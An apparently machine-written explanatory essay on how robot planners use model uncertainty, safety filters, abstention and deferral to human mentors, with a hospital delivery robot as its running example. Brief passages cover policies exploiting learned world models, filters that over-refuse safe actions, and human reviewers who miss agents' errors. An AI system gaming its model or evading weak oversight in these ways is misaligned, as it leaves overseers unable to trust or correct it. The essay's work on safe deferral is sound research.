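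It also helps that the robot usually has another route. Rewards have an arbitrary zero point, so the worst-case comparison needs a reference. The robot's average behaviour on the training map worked best in their tests. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, since a route like those in training was usually still available.

### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

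*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter that protects against both known and unfamiliar dangers. A safety filter checks the actions that a separate policy proposes and replaces those that would lead to a failure. It can learn from a world model's predictions, but these may be too favourable. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated car drives into an area missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe. A filter trained on that prediction would let the car enter the area.

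Their filter, UNISafe, works as follows:

1. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each internal state z of the world model a margin ℓ(z), which is negative in a failure.
2. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and each member also estimates how random that state is.
3. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the members predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, so u measures mainly epistemic uncertainty.
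4. Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold ε for u.
5. The filter uses the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. This combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition is too unfamiliar.
6. Reinforcement learning inside the world model finds a fallback policy that keeps the lowest future margin as high as possible. If even that policy would let the margin fall too low after a proposed action, the filter replaces the action.

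Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives percentages from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
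| Both (UNISafe) | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Both, with random noise included in u | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63 | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| COMBO | 47 | 41 | 12 | 55 |

Avoiding only known failures or only unfamiliar plans left the failure rate at 28% or higher, while avoiding both lowered it to 20%. The filter trained on successes had half as many recordings, so the comparison isn't exact. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same combination.

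The measure that included random noise had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but it left 28% of the runs unfinished. A filter that penalises such noise keeps blocking actions the robot has practised many times.

Conservative training alone did worse than the plain filter for known failures. COMBO, which also applies the conservative Q-learning penalty to simulated transitions, did no better than using no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that these methods shift the learned values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A planner that only ranks plans can tolerate such a shift better than a filter that must accept or refuse each action.

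The filter also worked on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had ended with the tower collapsing. 8% of the replays failed with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter that used only known failures.

### What the threshold guarantees

For the block task, Seo and colleagues set the threshold with 100 held-out recordings. They took the 95th percentile of u within each recording and used the 96th smallest of the 100 results. With 95% probability, a new recording of the same kind will have at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold.

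The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not how many dangerous transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar. Any higher threshold also satisfies the guarantee, even an infinite one that never flags anything. In a test with a simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to about 44%.

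Unfamiliarity is most useful when failure data are scarce. In another car test, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert drives that never entered the danger zone and added different numbers of random drives, some of which did. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, so guessing gives 50%.

| Random drives | Known failures only | Known failures and unfamiliarity |
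|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

The car experiments also had a case like the covered walkway. The area outside a central box was safe but missing from the data, and a car could enter it while avoiding the obstacle. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity penalty there, so that the filter would not become too cautious. They could do this only because they already knew the area was safe.

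### Hazards that cause no disagreement

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared several uncertainty measures on two simulated robots. It scored them by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions had an AUC of 0.90 for finding the 10% of transitions with the largest prediction errors, but only 0.79 for finding the 10% furthest from the training data. An ensemble's members can agree on transitions far from the training data, sometimes because their predictions there are right.

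Finding errors is more useful to a planner than measuring distance, but Lu and colleagues also found that errors can become harder to find under optimisation. On one robot, the rank correlation between the standard deviation and the true error fell from 0.82 on recordings made by other policies to 0.61 on simulated runs by policies that had learned to exploit the model. On the other robot, it stayed at 0.79.

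In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The members of UNISafe's ensemble had all learned from the same drives, so they shared the error.

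Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. When recent prediction errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and judges safety by the worst of them. The error rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

This method can detect errors that the whole ensemble shares, but only after the robot has started to slide. It also can't detect cost errors, such as a correctly predicted near miss that the cost model scores as harmless.

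### Penalising disagreement near obstacles

An uncertainty penalty can miss familiar dangers, which may explain why one failed in Wang's (2026) experiments in *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It had a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, but no direct measurement of how the obstacles moved. At each step the planner compared 50 action sequences, each ten steps long. The cost of a sequence was the final distance to the goal, plus a small penalty for large actions and λ times a risk term. Wang kept the world model and planner the same and tested each of four risk terms in 200 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

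| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model disagreement | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision model | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Predicted time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26 | 4 | 1 |

Wang attributes the rise to disagreement often being high in open space with sparse data and low near moving obstacles, which were fairly predictable once the lidar had detected them. The penalty therefore favoured predictable routes, including narrow passages beside obstacles. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

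These figures don't support Wang's description of disagreement as anti-correlated with safety, if that means it is a reliable reverse signal. Disagreement predicted collisions slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. The rise from 26% to 34% isn't conclusive. Wang tested the difference between disagreement and the collision model, which is clear, but didn't test the rise itself. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The experiment is much better evidence that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm.

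The ensemble had only three members, so its spread is a noisy measure. For a single predicted number, the standard deviation of three Gaussian scores typically varies by about half its average from one set of three to another. Averaging over ten steps reduces this noise, but a larger ensemble might still have performed differently.

The lidar term worked best, but it had an unusual advantage because it directly estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the simulation defines a collision as that distance falling below a limit. A hospital robot can use such a sensor to avoid drip stands, but it has no comparable sensor for telling whether a patient is frightened.

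### How far the collision model was tested

The learned collision model is more relevant to costs that no sensor measures. Wang trained a small network on about 50,000 pairs of states and actions, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The network cut the collision rate from 26% to 14%, a reduction of slightly less than half, although Wang calls it an order of magnitude.

The network's AUC of 0.97 comes from cross-validation, in which a model trains on four fifths of a dataset and predicts the rest, in rotation. It therefore measures how well the network predicts data similar to its training data. The figure is also surprisingly high, because the network's inputs were the robot's position, heading, velocities and action, but not the positions of the obstacles, which changed at random between episodes. If neighbouring steps from one episode were split between the training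 and test data, the network could have learned where that episode's obstacles were, which would inflate the AUC.

The planner's own episodes are a better test because the planner chose the actions, and the collision model still reduced collisions. But these episodes took place in the same kind of arena as the training data. Wang did not test the collision model with a new kind of obstacle or a changed floor.

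Wang recommends checking any proposed risk signal against labelled outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its AUC is below 0.65. This is sensible for familiar dangers, but it could reject a useful signal for unfamiliar ones, because the labelled data contain few or no examples of them. For example, disagreement might not predict spills at all on a hundred thousand corridor trips and still be high in the kitchen.

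### Why the studies disagree

The results are easier to reconcile when we compare what each system was uncertain about and what else protected it. We should also include the driving experiment by Henaff and colleagues in this comparison.

| Study | Uncertain about | Use of uncertainty | Separate protection from known dangers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The reward for each terrain | Worst case | The designer's reward function | Less lava entered |
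| Henaff and colleagues | The next state | Soft penalty | Handwritten cost for closeness to cars | Failures from 100% to 26.5% |
| Seo and colleagues | The next state | Hard limit | Failure classifier | Failures from 30% to 20% |
| Wang | The next state | Soft penalty | None | Collisions from 26% to 34% |

When Wang's planner used disagreement, it had no other term for collisions. Its world model had trained in the same kind of arena, so most of the collisions were probably familiar dangers, like those at the laundry doors. Disagreement is a poor substitute for a collision cost when the dangers are familiar. Seo and colleagues added disagreement to a classifier that already covered known failures, which reduced the remaining failures. Wang tested each risk term separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding disagreement would have improved the collision model.

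The difference between a soft penalty and a hard limit may also matter. A hard limit ignores differences in uncertainty below the threshold, while a soft penalty with a large λ lets small differences between familiar plans affect the choice, even if they are mostly noise. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a soft uncertainty penalty for the block task, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe cut failures to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished. But UNISafe also added the failure classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard limit. Henaff and colleagues' result also shows that a soft penalty can work well.

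Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything relevant and costs change abruptly. A hospital ward is such a setting, so the robot's designers would do best to train a cost model on the recorded collisions and use uncertainty as an additional protection.

### The price of caution

Whether a planner should avoid unfamiliar plans depends on how likely they are to be dangerous and how bad the danger is. Suppose the familiar corridor costs 10, and an unfamiliar route costs 5 if it is safe and 40 if it is not. The unfamiliar route is better on average if the chance of danger is below one in seven. If a dangerous route costs 1,000, the chance has to be below about one in 200. A planner that always assumes the worst avoids the route even when the chance of danger is below these thresholds, and because it never tries the route, it never learns whether the route is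 safe.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how cautious safety filters were when the rate of missed dangers was held constant. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and a filter braked the ball if it classified an action as unsafe. They calibrated the filter's threshold on actions already labelled as dangerous, so that it would accept at most 2% of them on average. They compared filters that used different internal representations of the camera image.

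| Representation | Safe actions refused | Dangers due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The separate network reduced this to 7% without lowering the share of goals reached. A planner can therefore be cautious and still reach nearly as many goals if its filter distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones.

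The world model's own representation held little information about where the block was. If a safe and a dangerous situation have the same representation, a filter that relies on it can refuse the dangerous one only by refusing both. Mootz and colleagues measured this effect by sorting recorded actions into groups with similar representations. A filter that makes one decision per group and misses no recorded danger must refuse every safe action that shares a group with a dangerous one. Such a filter would refuse about 96% of the safe actions with the world model's representation and about 45% with the separate network's. The trained filters refused fewer safe actions because they could distinguish actions within a group and were allowed to miss 2% of the dangers.

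When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of missed dangers from 2% to 0.2%, refusals of safe actions rose from 16% to 28% with the separate network and from 30% to 67% with the world model's own representation.

Mootz and colleagues' calibration provides the limit on missed dangers that UNISafe lacks, but only for dangers like the labelled ones. The 2% limit is also an average over all the labelled dangers. The filter that barely detected the block met the limit overall but accepted 15% of the dangers that the block caused. The labelled actions were also random, and they leave the extension to actions chosen by the planner for future work.

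### When no familiar plan is safe

If the corridor fills with smoke, a planner that minimises unfamiliarity could still choose it over the walkway, because the corridor is more like the recorded trips.

A robot can also get stuck. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to move a globe past a vase, and they disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its observations. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and the fallback policy couldn't return the arm to a familiar one. Cao and Bansal's own filter completed more tasks, with somewhat more failures. They argue that failures are worse than unfinished tasks because a toppled vase can't be undone. That holds for this task, but leaving a task unfinished can also do harm, for example if the task is to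 deliver insulin.

Seo and colleagues added a rule that the robot halts and asks for human help when the fallback action is itself too unfamiliar. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour that the world model could handle, and halted when the images differed too much from the training data.

Halting avoids harm only if the robot can stop safely where it is. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the ball came to rest without any later contact in all 2,500 braking tests. A hospital robot that stops in a fire door could block an evacuation, and one that brakes on a wet floor might slide into a patient.

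## Abstaining and deferring to humans

A robot abstains when it halts, and defers when it calls a nurse or switches to a trusted fallback. The fallback is usually a simpler controller whose behaviour the engineers understand, such as one that brakes for anything in its path. A pessimistic planner instead adjusts the scores and acts on them, even when every available plan scores badly.

### When a question is worth its cost

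Suppose that asking costs h, which covers the person's time and the delay, and that the answer reveals every plan's true cost. Let E be the average over everything the planner considers possible. If the planner acts without asking, it picks the plan with the lowest expected cost and expects to pay min E[c(p)]. If it asks, it can pick the cheapest plan whatever the answer is, so it expects to pay h + E[min c(p)]. It should therefore ask when

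min E[c(p)] − E[min c(p)] > h.

The left side is the value of the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero when the same plan would be best whatever the person replied. If the answer is only partly informative, each plan's expected cost given the answer replaces its true cost in the second term.

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of labeling it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of h, the system should reject any input whose most probable label has a probability below 1 − h.

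In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a corridor that costs 10 and an unfamiliar route that costs 5 if it is safe and 40 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is p and asking a human costs 2, the expected cost is 10 for the corridor, 5 + 35p for the unfamiliar route and 7 + 5p for asking first. Asking has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 7% and 60%. Below that range the robot should take the unfamiliar route without asking, and above it the robot should take the corridor, because the answer is too unlikely to change its choice to justify the cost of asking.

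### Asking on the delivery robot's routes

The hospital robot has no reliable value for p, so its engineers might use ensemble disagreement as a rough substitute. Suppose the robot asks a nurse whenever the standard deviation for the plan with the lowest mean score exceeds 2. Asking adds 2 to the total cost, and the nurse knows the true costs.

When the robot can choose between the corridor and the kitchen, the kitchen has the lower mean but a standard deviation of 4.42, so the robot asks. It then takes the corridor, at a total cost of 12. When the wet floor is also an option, it has the lowest mean and a standard deviation of only 0.71, so the robot doesn't ask and incurs a cost of 40.

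Asking a human is more useful when no familiar plan is available. Suppose a fire closes the corridor, leaving the kitchen and a new covered walkway. The four models predict costs of 3, 17, 9 and 15 for the walkway (mean 11, standard deviation about 5.5), and its true cost is 8. A pessimistic planner chooses the kitchen at every λ because its mean and standard deviation are both lower, but the nurse would send the robot along the walkway.

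| Routes available | Lowest mean | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Ask if disagreement exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, kitchen | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Corridor, kitchen, wet floor | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Kitchen, walkway | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The engineers can combine the two methods by having the robot rank the plans by pessimistic score, then ask a human only when disagreement about the top-ranked plan exceeds 2. The resulting cost is 10 in the first and third cases, but still 40 in the second.

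These figures also leave out what the robot learns. If it remembers the nurse's answer about the kitchen, one question spread over 100 deliveries adds only 0.02 to the cost of each.

### Driving in unfamiliar scenes

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested both pessimism and deferral in a driving simulator. They trained an ensemble of networks on recorded drives in one town. Each network estimated how likely an expert driver was to follow a given path, and the planner used gradients to find a path that scored well and led to the goal. Low likelihood was thus equivalent to high cost.

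The cars then had to handle hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which appeared in the training town. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation. Each column covers between 40 and 70 drives.

| How the planner scored a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
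| Most favourable network | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the networks | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Least favourable network | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Both the average and the worst-case score across the networks beat a single network everywhere, but the cars still failed at most of the roundabouts. Filos and colleagues therefore had the car request an expert's path when the variance of the networks' scores for its chosen path exceeded a threshold. The car then followed the expert's path and retrained on it. On the tasks where pessimism had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations.

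The expert in these tests was the simulator's own autopilot, which had also produced the training drives. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement can be used to choose useful moments to ask the expert. It doesn't show how a human driver would cope with the questions, because the autopilot answers instantly and has no lapses in attention.

### A language-model planner that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots that take spoken or written instructions. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls, and dangerous if one is metal. KnowNo handles such an instruction as follows:

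1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from about 400 example scenarios with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses among the remaining options, or halts the robot if none is right.

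For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the language model gave to the correct option at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, even though the robot's early actions affect what it sees later. If the target success rate is 85%, the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration scenarios. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, people answer correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen steps.

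In a test with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorted food items by a person's tastes. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it couldn't always execute the step it had chosen.

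Ren and colleagues deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, which partly explains the high rates of asking. Calibration can also compensate for a poor language model by making the system ask more questions. With GPT-3.5, an older model that favoured some answer letters over others, the system still chose correctly in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86% of them.

KnowNo also avoids part of the selection problem described earlier, because its calibration examples go through the same option generator and scoring as later tasks. It would lose that protection if engineers replaced the generator with one that searched harder for high-scoring options.

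### Falling back to a worst-case controller

An autonomous car may not have time to ask a human what to do when a pedestrian is in front of it. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, a system that switches to a second controller instead. It predicts the pedestrian's path with an ensemble of neural networks trained on recordings of real pedestrians. While the networks' predictions agree, the car plans around their average. When their disagreement passes a conformal threshold, the car stops using the predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

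The tests used held-out recordings and altered versions of them in which the pedestrian ran straight at the car. The car avoided every collision and reached its goal in most cases. A rival method that relied on learned predictions with conformal margins was less safe when pedestrians behaved strangely. Another that always used calibrated reachable sets was too cautious around ordinary pedestrians.

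The fallback replaces a learned prediction with a physical limit that engineers can defend, although a cyclist might exceed it. This helps with errors in predicted outcomes, but a learned cost has no obvious equivalent of a maximum speed, since nobody can state a useful upper limit on how badly a patient might react to a robot. The car also switches to the fallback only when its networks disagree, so it would stay with its ordinary planner if they all made the same wrong prediction.

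### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

The theoretical work studies whether a system can learn to act well, avoid disasters it has never seen and eventually stop asking for help. Without any help, a system can't learn to act well while avoiding such disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the system can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

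Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with access to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Before each action the agent does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the world models it considers possible.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β.
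3. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
4. It draws one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

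Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's candidates, and that real rewards are always above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. They prove no rate for either result, so the agent might need help for an extremely long time.

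Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise, there is a "doomsday" model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. If the agent initially gives this model probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in 10,000, keeping this chance below 5% requires a β of at least 0.999995.

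The proof works because no experience before the event can favour the true world over the doomsday model. If β is high enough, the doomsday model therefore stays in the agent's set, and any policy that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The hospital robot's ensemble has no such pessimistic model, because its four models learned from the same trips and agree about the wet floor. Cohen and Hutter's agent would not drop a model that predicts disaster there until the mentor had crossed a wet floor safely.

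The same argument applies to harmless novelties, such as passing a new vending machine for the first time, so an agent with a very high β may avoid those too. The calculation is also intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

### How often such an agent must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) derives explicit rates under different assumptions. In its setting, each decision carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe across all T decisions. It learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They assume local generalisation, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

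This assumption alone isn't enough. They prove that in the worst case, if the share of decisions an agent asks about falls to zero as T grows, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, each with its own safe action, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million decisions. Its questions cover at most 1,000 groups, so it must guess between two actions in at least 9,000 others. With L = 1, each wrong guess in their construction carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

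The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent mostly follows its current best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the situation is far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The gap between the agent's chance of catastrophe and the mentor's then shrinks to zero, as does the share of decisions on which the agent asks.

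The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of decisions where the system asks a question is T to the power −1/(4n + 2), where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions this is 10% with one feature, 25% with two and 72% with ten. A real system might ask much less than the bound allows, but a camera image has far more than ten features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a hospital would get many fewer questions.

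The 2025 paper extends the result to worlds where actions have lasting effects and the agent must also earn a high reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee compares the two from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent could satisfy it even after ruining everything. Their separate theorem about unprecedented events protects against that outcome.

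### Errors made with confidence

The robot crosses the wet floor without asking because its models agree. Lowering the disagreement threshold wouldn't help much, because any threshold low enough to flag the wet floor (standard deviation 0.71) would also make the robot ask about the corridor on every trip.

The best general protection is to have the robot ask about some plans regardless of how uncertain it is. For example, a nurse could check a random 1% of plans, which would give a 63% chance of checking at least one of the first 100 plans that cross a wet floor. This works for frequent errors with mild consequences, but 100 crossings are too many if each might injure someone.

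With KnowNo, a robot acts without asking for help when calibration leaves it a single option, and it makes a confident error if that option is wrong. Calibration limits how often this happens but doesn't identify individual errors. A robot with a 95% target could still make up to 50 such errors in 1,000 deliveries. The guarantee applies only to tasks like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't cover a hazard that none of them contained.

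Asking before deployment is more promising. In Reddy, Dragan and colleagues' (2019) *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a system called ReQueST uses a world model to imagine trajectories and asks a person to label them as good, neutral or unsafe. It searches for trajectories with

- the greatest disagreement among the reward models,
- the highest predicted reward,
- the lowest predicted reward, or
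- the greatest distance from trajectories already labelled.

After each round, ReQueST retrains the reward models on the new labels, and the person can stop when the models seem right. The second search matters most for the wet floor because it looks for plans with high predicted reward, whether or not the models disagree. It could therefore find plan C and show it to a nurse before any robot had tried it. Conservative objective models use a similar search during training, but they raise the predicted cost of whatever they find. ReQueST asks a person, so it can also learn that an unfamiliar route is safe.

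Reddy and colleagues tested this in a navigation task with a trap that the agent rarely came near during training. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for real trajectories misclassified every unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The "users" in this experiment were programs that always gave the correct label.

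*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a simulated arena in which an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, but only 10 hours rating clips the model generated. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

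The method works only if the danger is visible in the imagined trajectory. If the floor is wet but the world model predicts a dry one, the nurse approves the plan. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise when a trajectory is unsafe or about to become unsafe, which is easier with a cliff edge than with a drug trolley left in the wrong corridor.

### How many questions people can answer

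Contreras and colleagues set their threshold to flag 4% of familiar cases by mistake, and estimated a rate of 4.4% for their own calibration data. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that each make 50 deliveries a day, and a monitor with a 4.4% false-alarm rate judges each delivery once. Staff would get about 44 needless questions a day, and answering them would take about 2.2 hours at three minutes each. If one delivery in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 90% of those, only about 2% of all questions would be about a dangerous delivery.

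The load is far heavier if the monitor checks once a second. A five-minute trip has 300 checks, so the same alarm rate per check would produce 13,200 alarms a day, although many would come in clusters. The engineers can avoid this by calibrating on the highest disagreement during each trip, much as Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of steps.

The rule for asking also reduces the load, because it rules out questions whose answers wouldn't change the plan. The rule becomes more complicated when several machines share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that can either search for missing information or ask a human whose attention is limited. When an agent has finished all its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether the agent searches again or asks. An agent that still has work it can do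 without the answer may have reason to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fixed points for human decisions in long tasks, because people can't approve every action. These points are chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and fewer approvals are required as an agent proves reliable. In the hospital, the robot would ask for approval more readily for a new route past intensive care than for one through an empty storeroom. But a good record on familiar routes is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, so approvals should be reduced separately for each kind of route.

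Deployed agents already ask for clarification fairly often. On the most complex goals, Anthropic's Claude did so in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Anthropic figures relayed by the software vendor Cosmic JS. Human involvement seems to fall as tasks get harder. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on Anthropic's public interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agents' tool calls in simple tasks and 67% in complex ones. None of these figures measures whether the agents asked about the right things.

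### When the reviewer is wrong

The worked example assumes a nurse who knows the true costs. If the nurse instead wrongly approves the kitchen with probability e, asking has an expected cost of 10 + 22e when the corridor is closed. Pessimism has a cost of 30, so asking is better unless e is above about 0.91. When the corridor is open, asking has an expected cost of 12 + 20e, so pessimism, with a cost of 10, is better even if the nurse is never wrong. An unreliable adviser is therefore still worth consulting when the planner's own choice would be very bad.

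Studies of people who supervise software agents suggest that e can be substantial and that reviewers may not notice their own mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised programming agents. Oversight failed when participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely, so a robot couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one by how sure the person sounded.

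More information doesn't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of an agent's steps. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also make people trust the agent too much. Time pressure adds to the problem. One software practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

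These studies concern code and other digital work, and a nurse may judge a wet floor better than a programmer judges an unfamiliar program. But an unfamiliar route may be dangerous because of the robot's braking distance or load, which the nurse has no reason to know.

Asking the human what they would do may work better than asking them to approve the agent's plan. In Cohen and Hutter's and Plaut and colleagues' work, the mentor chooses an action and never has to approve a plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken it. A nurse can answer "Which way would you take this tray?" from habit, but may give a quick yes to "Is this route all right?" The drawback of asking the first question is that the robot gives up any plan better than the nurse's.

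The engineers can also measure e by occasionally including plans whose true costs they know. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing only the outputs misses errors. A robot needs this supervision in any case, since a review after the trip can't prevent the spill.

### When waiting is dangerous

A robot that defers to a person needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an AI system that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. Their alternative, like the latent safety filter described earlier, replaces an unsafe action with one that leads back to safety. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, it was safer and performed tasks better than guardrails that only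 block actions.

A learned recovery policy can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so the robot still needs to ask a human for help. If a nurse typically answers within a minute, the robot should ask while the fallback can still keep it safe for at least that long. Filos and colleagues found that disagreement was a useful warning four seconds before a crash. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time. Four seconds may be enough for an automatic fallback, but it is very little time for a person who has been looking elsewhere.

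The hospital robot moves slowly and plans its whole route in advance, so it can usually ask for help before it enters the kitchen. If it is carrying insulin, h should include the delay from waiting for an answer. When the queue of questions is long enough, the familiar corridor can be the better choice even if the nurse knows a faster route.
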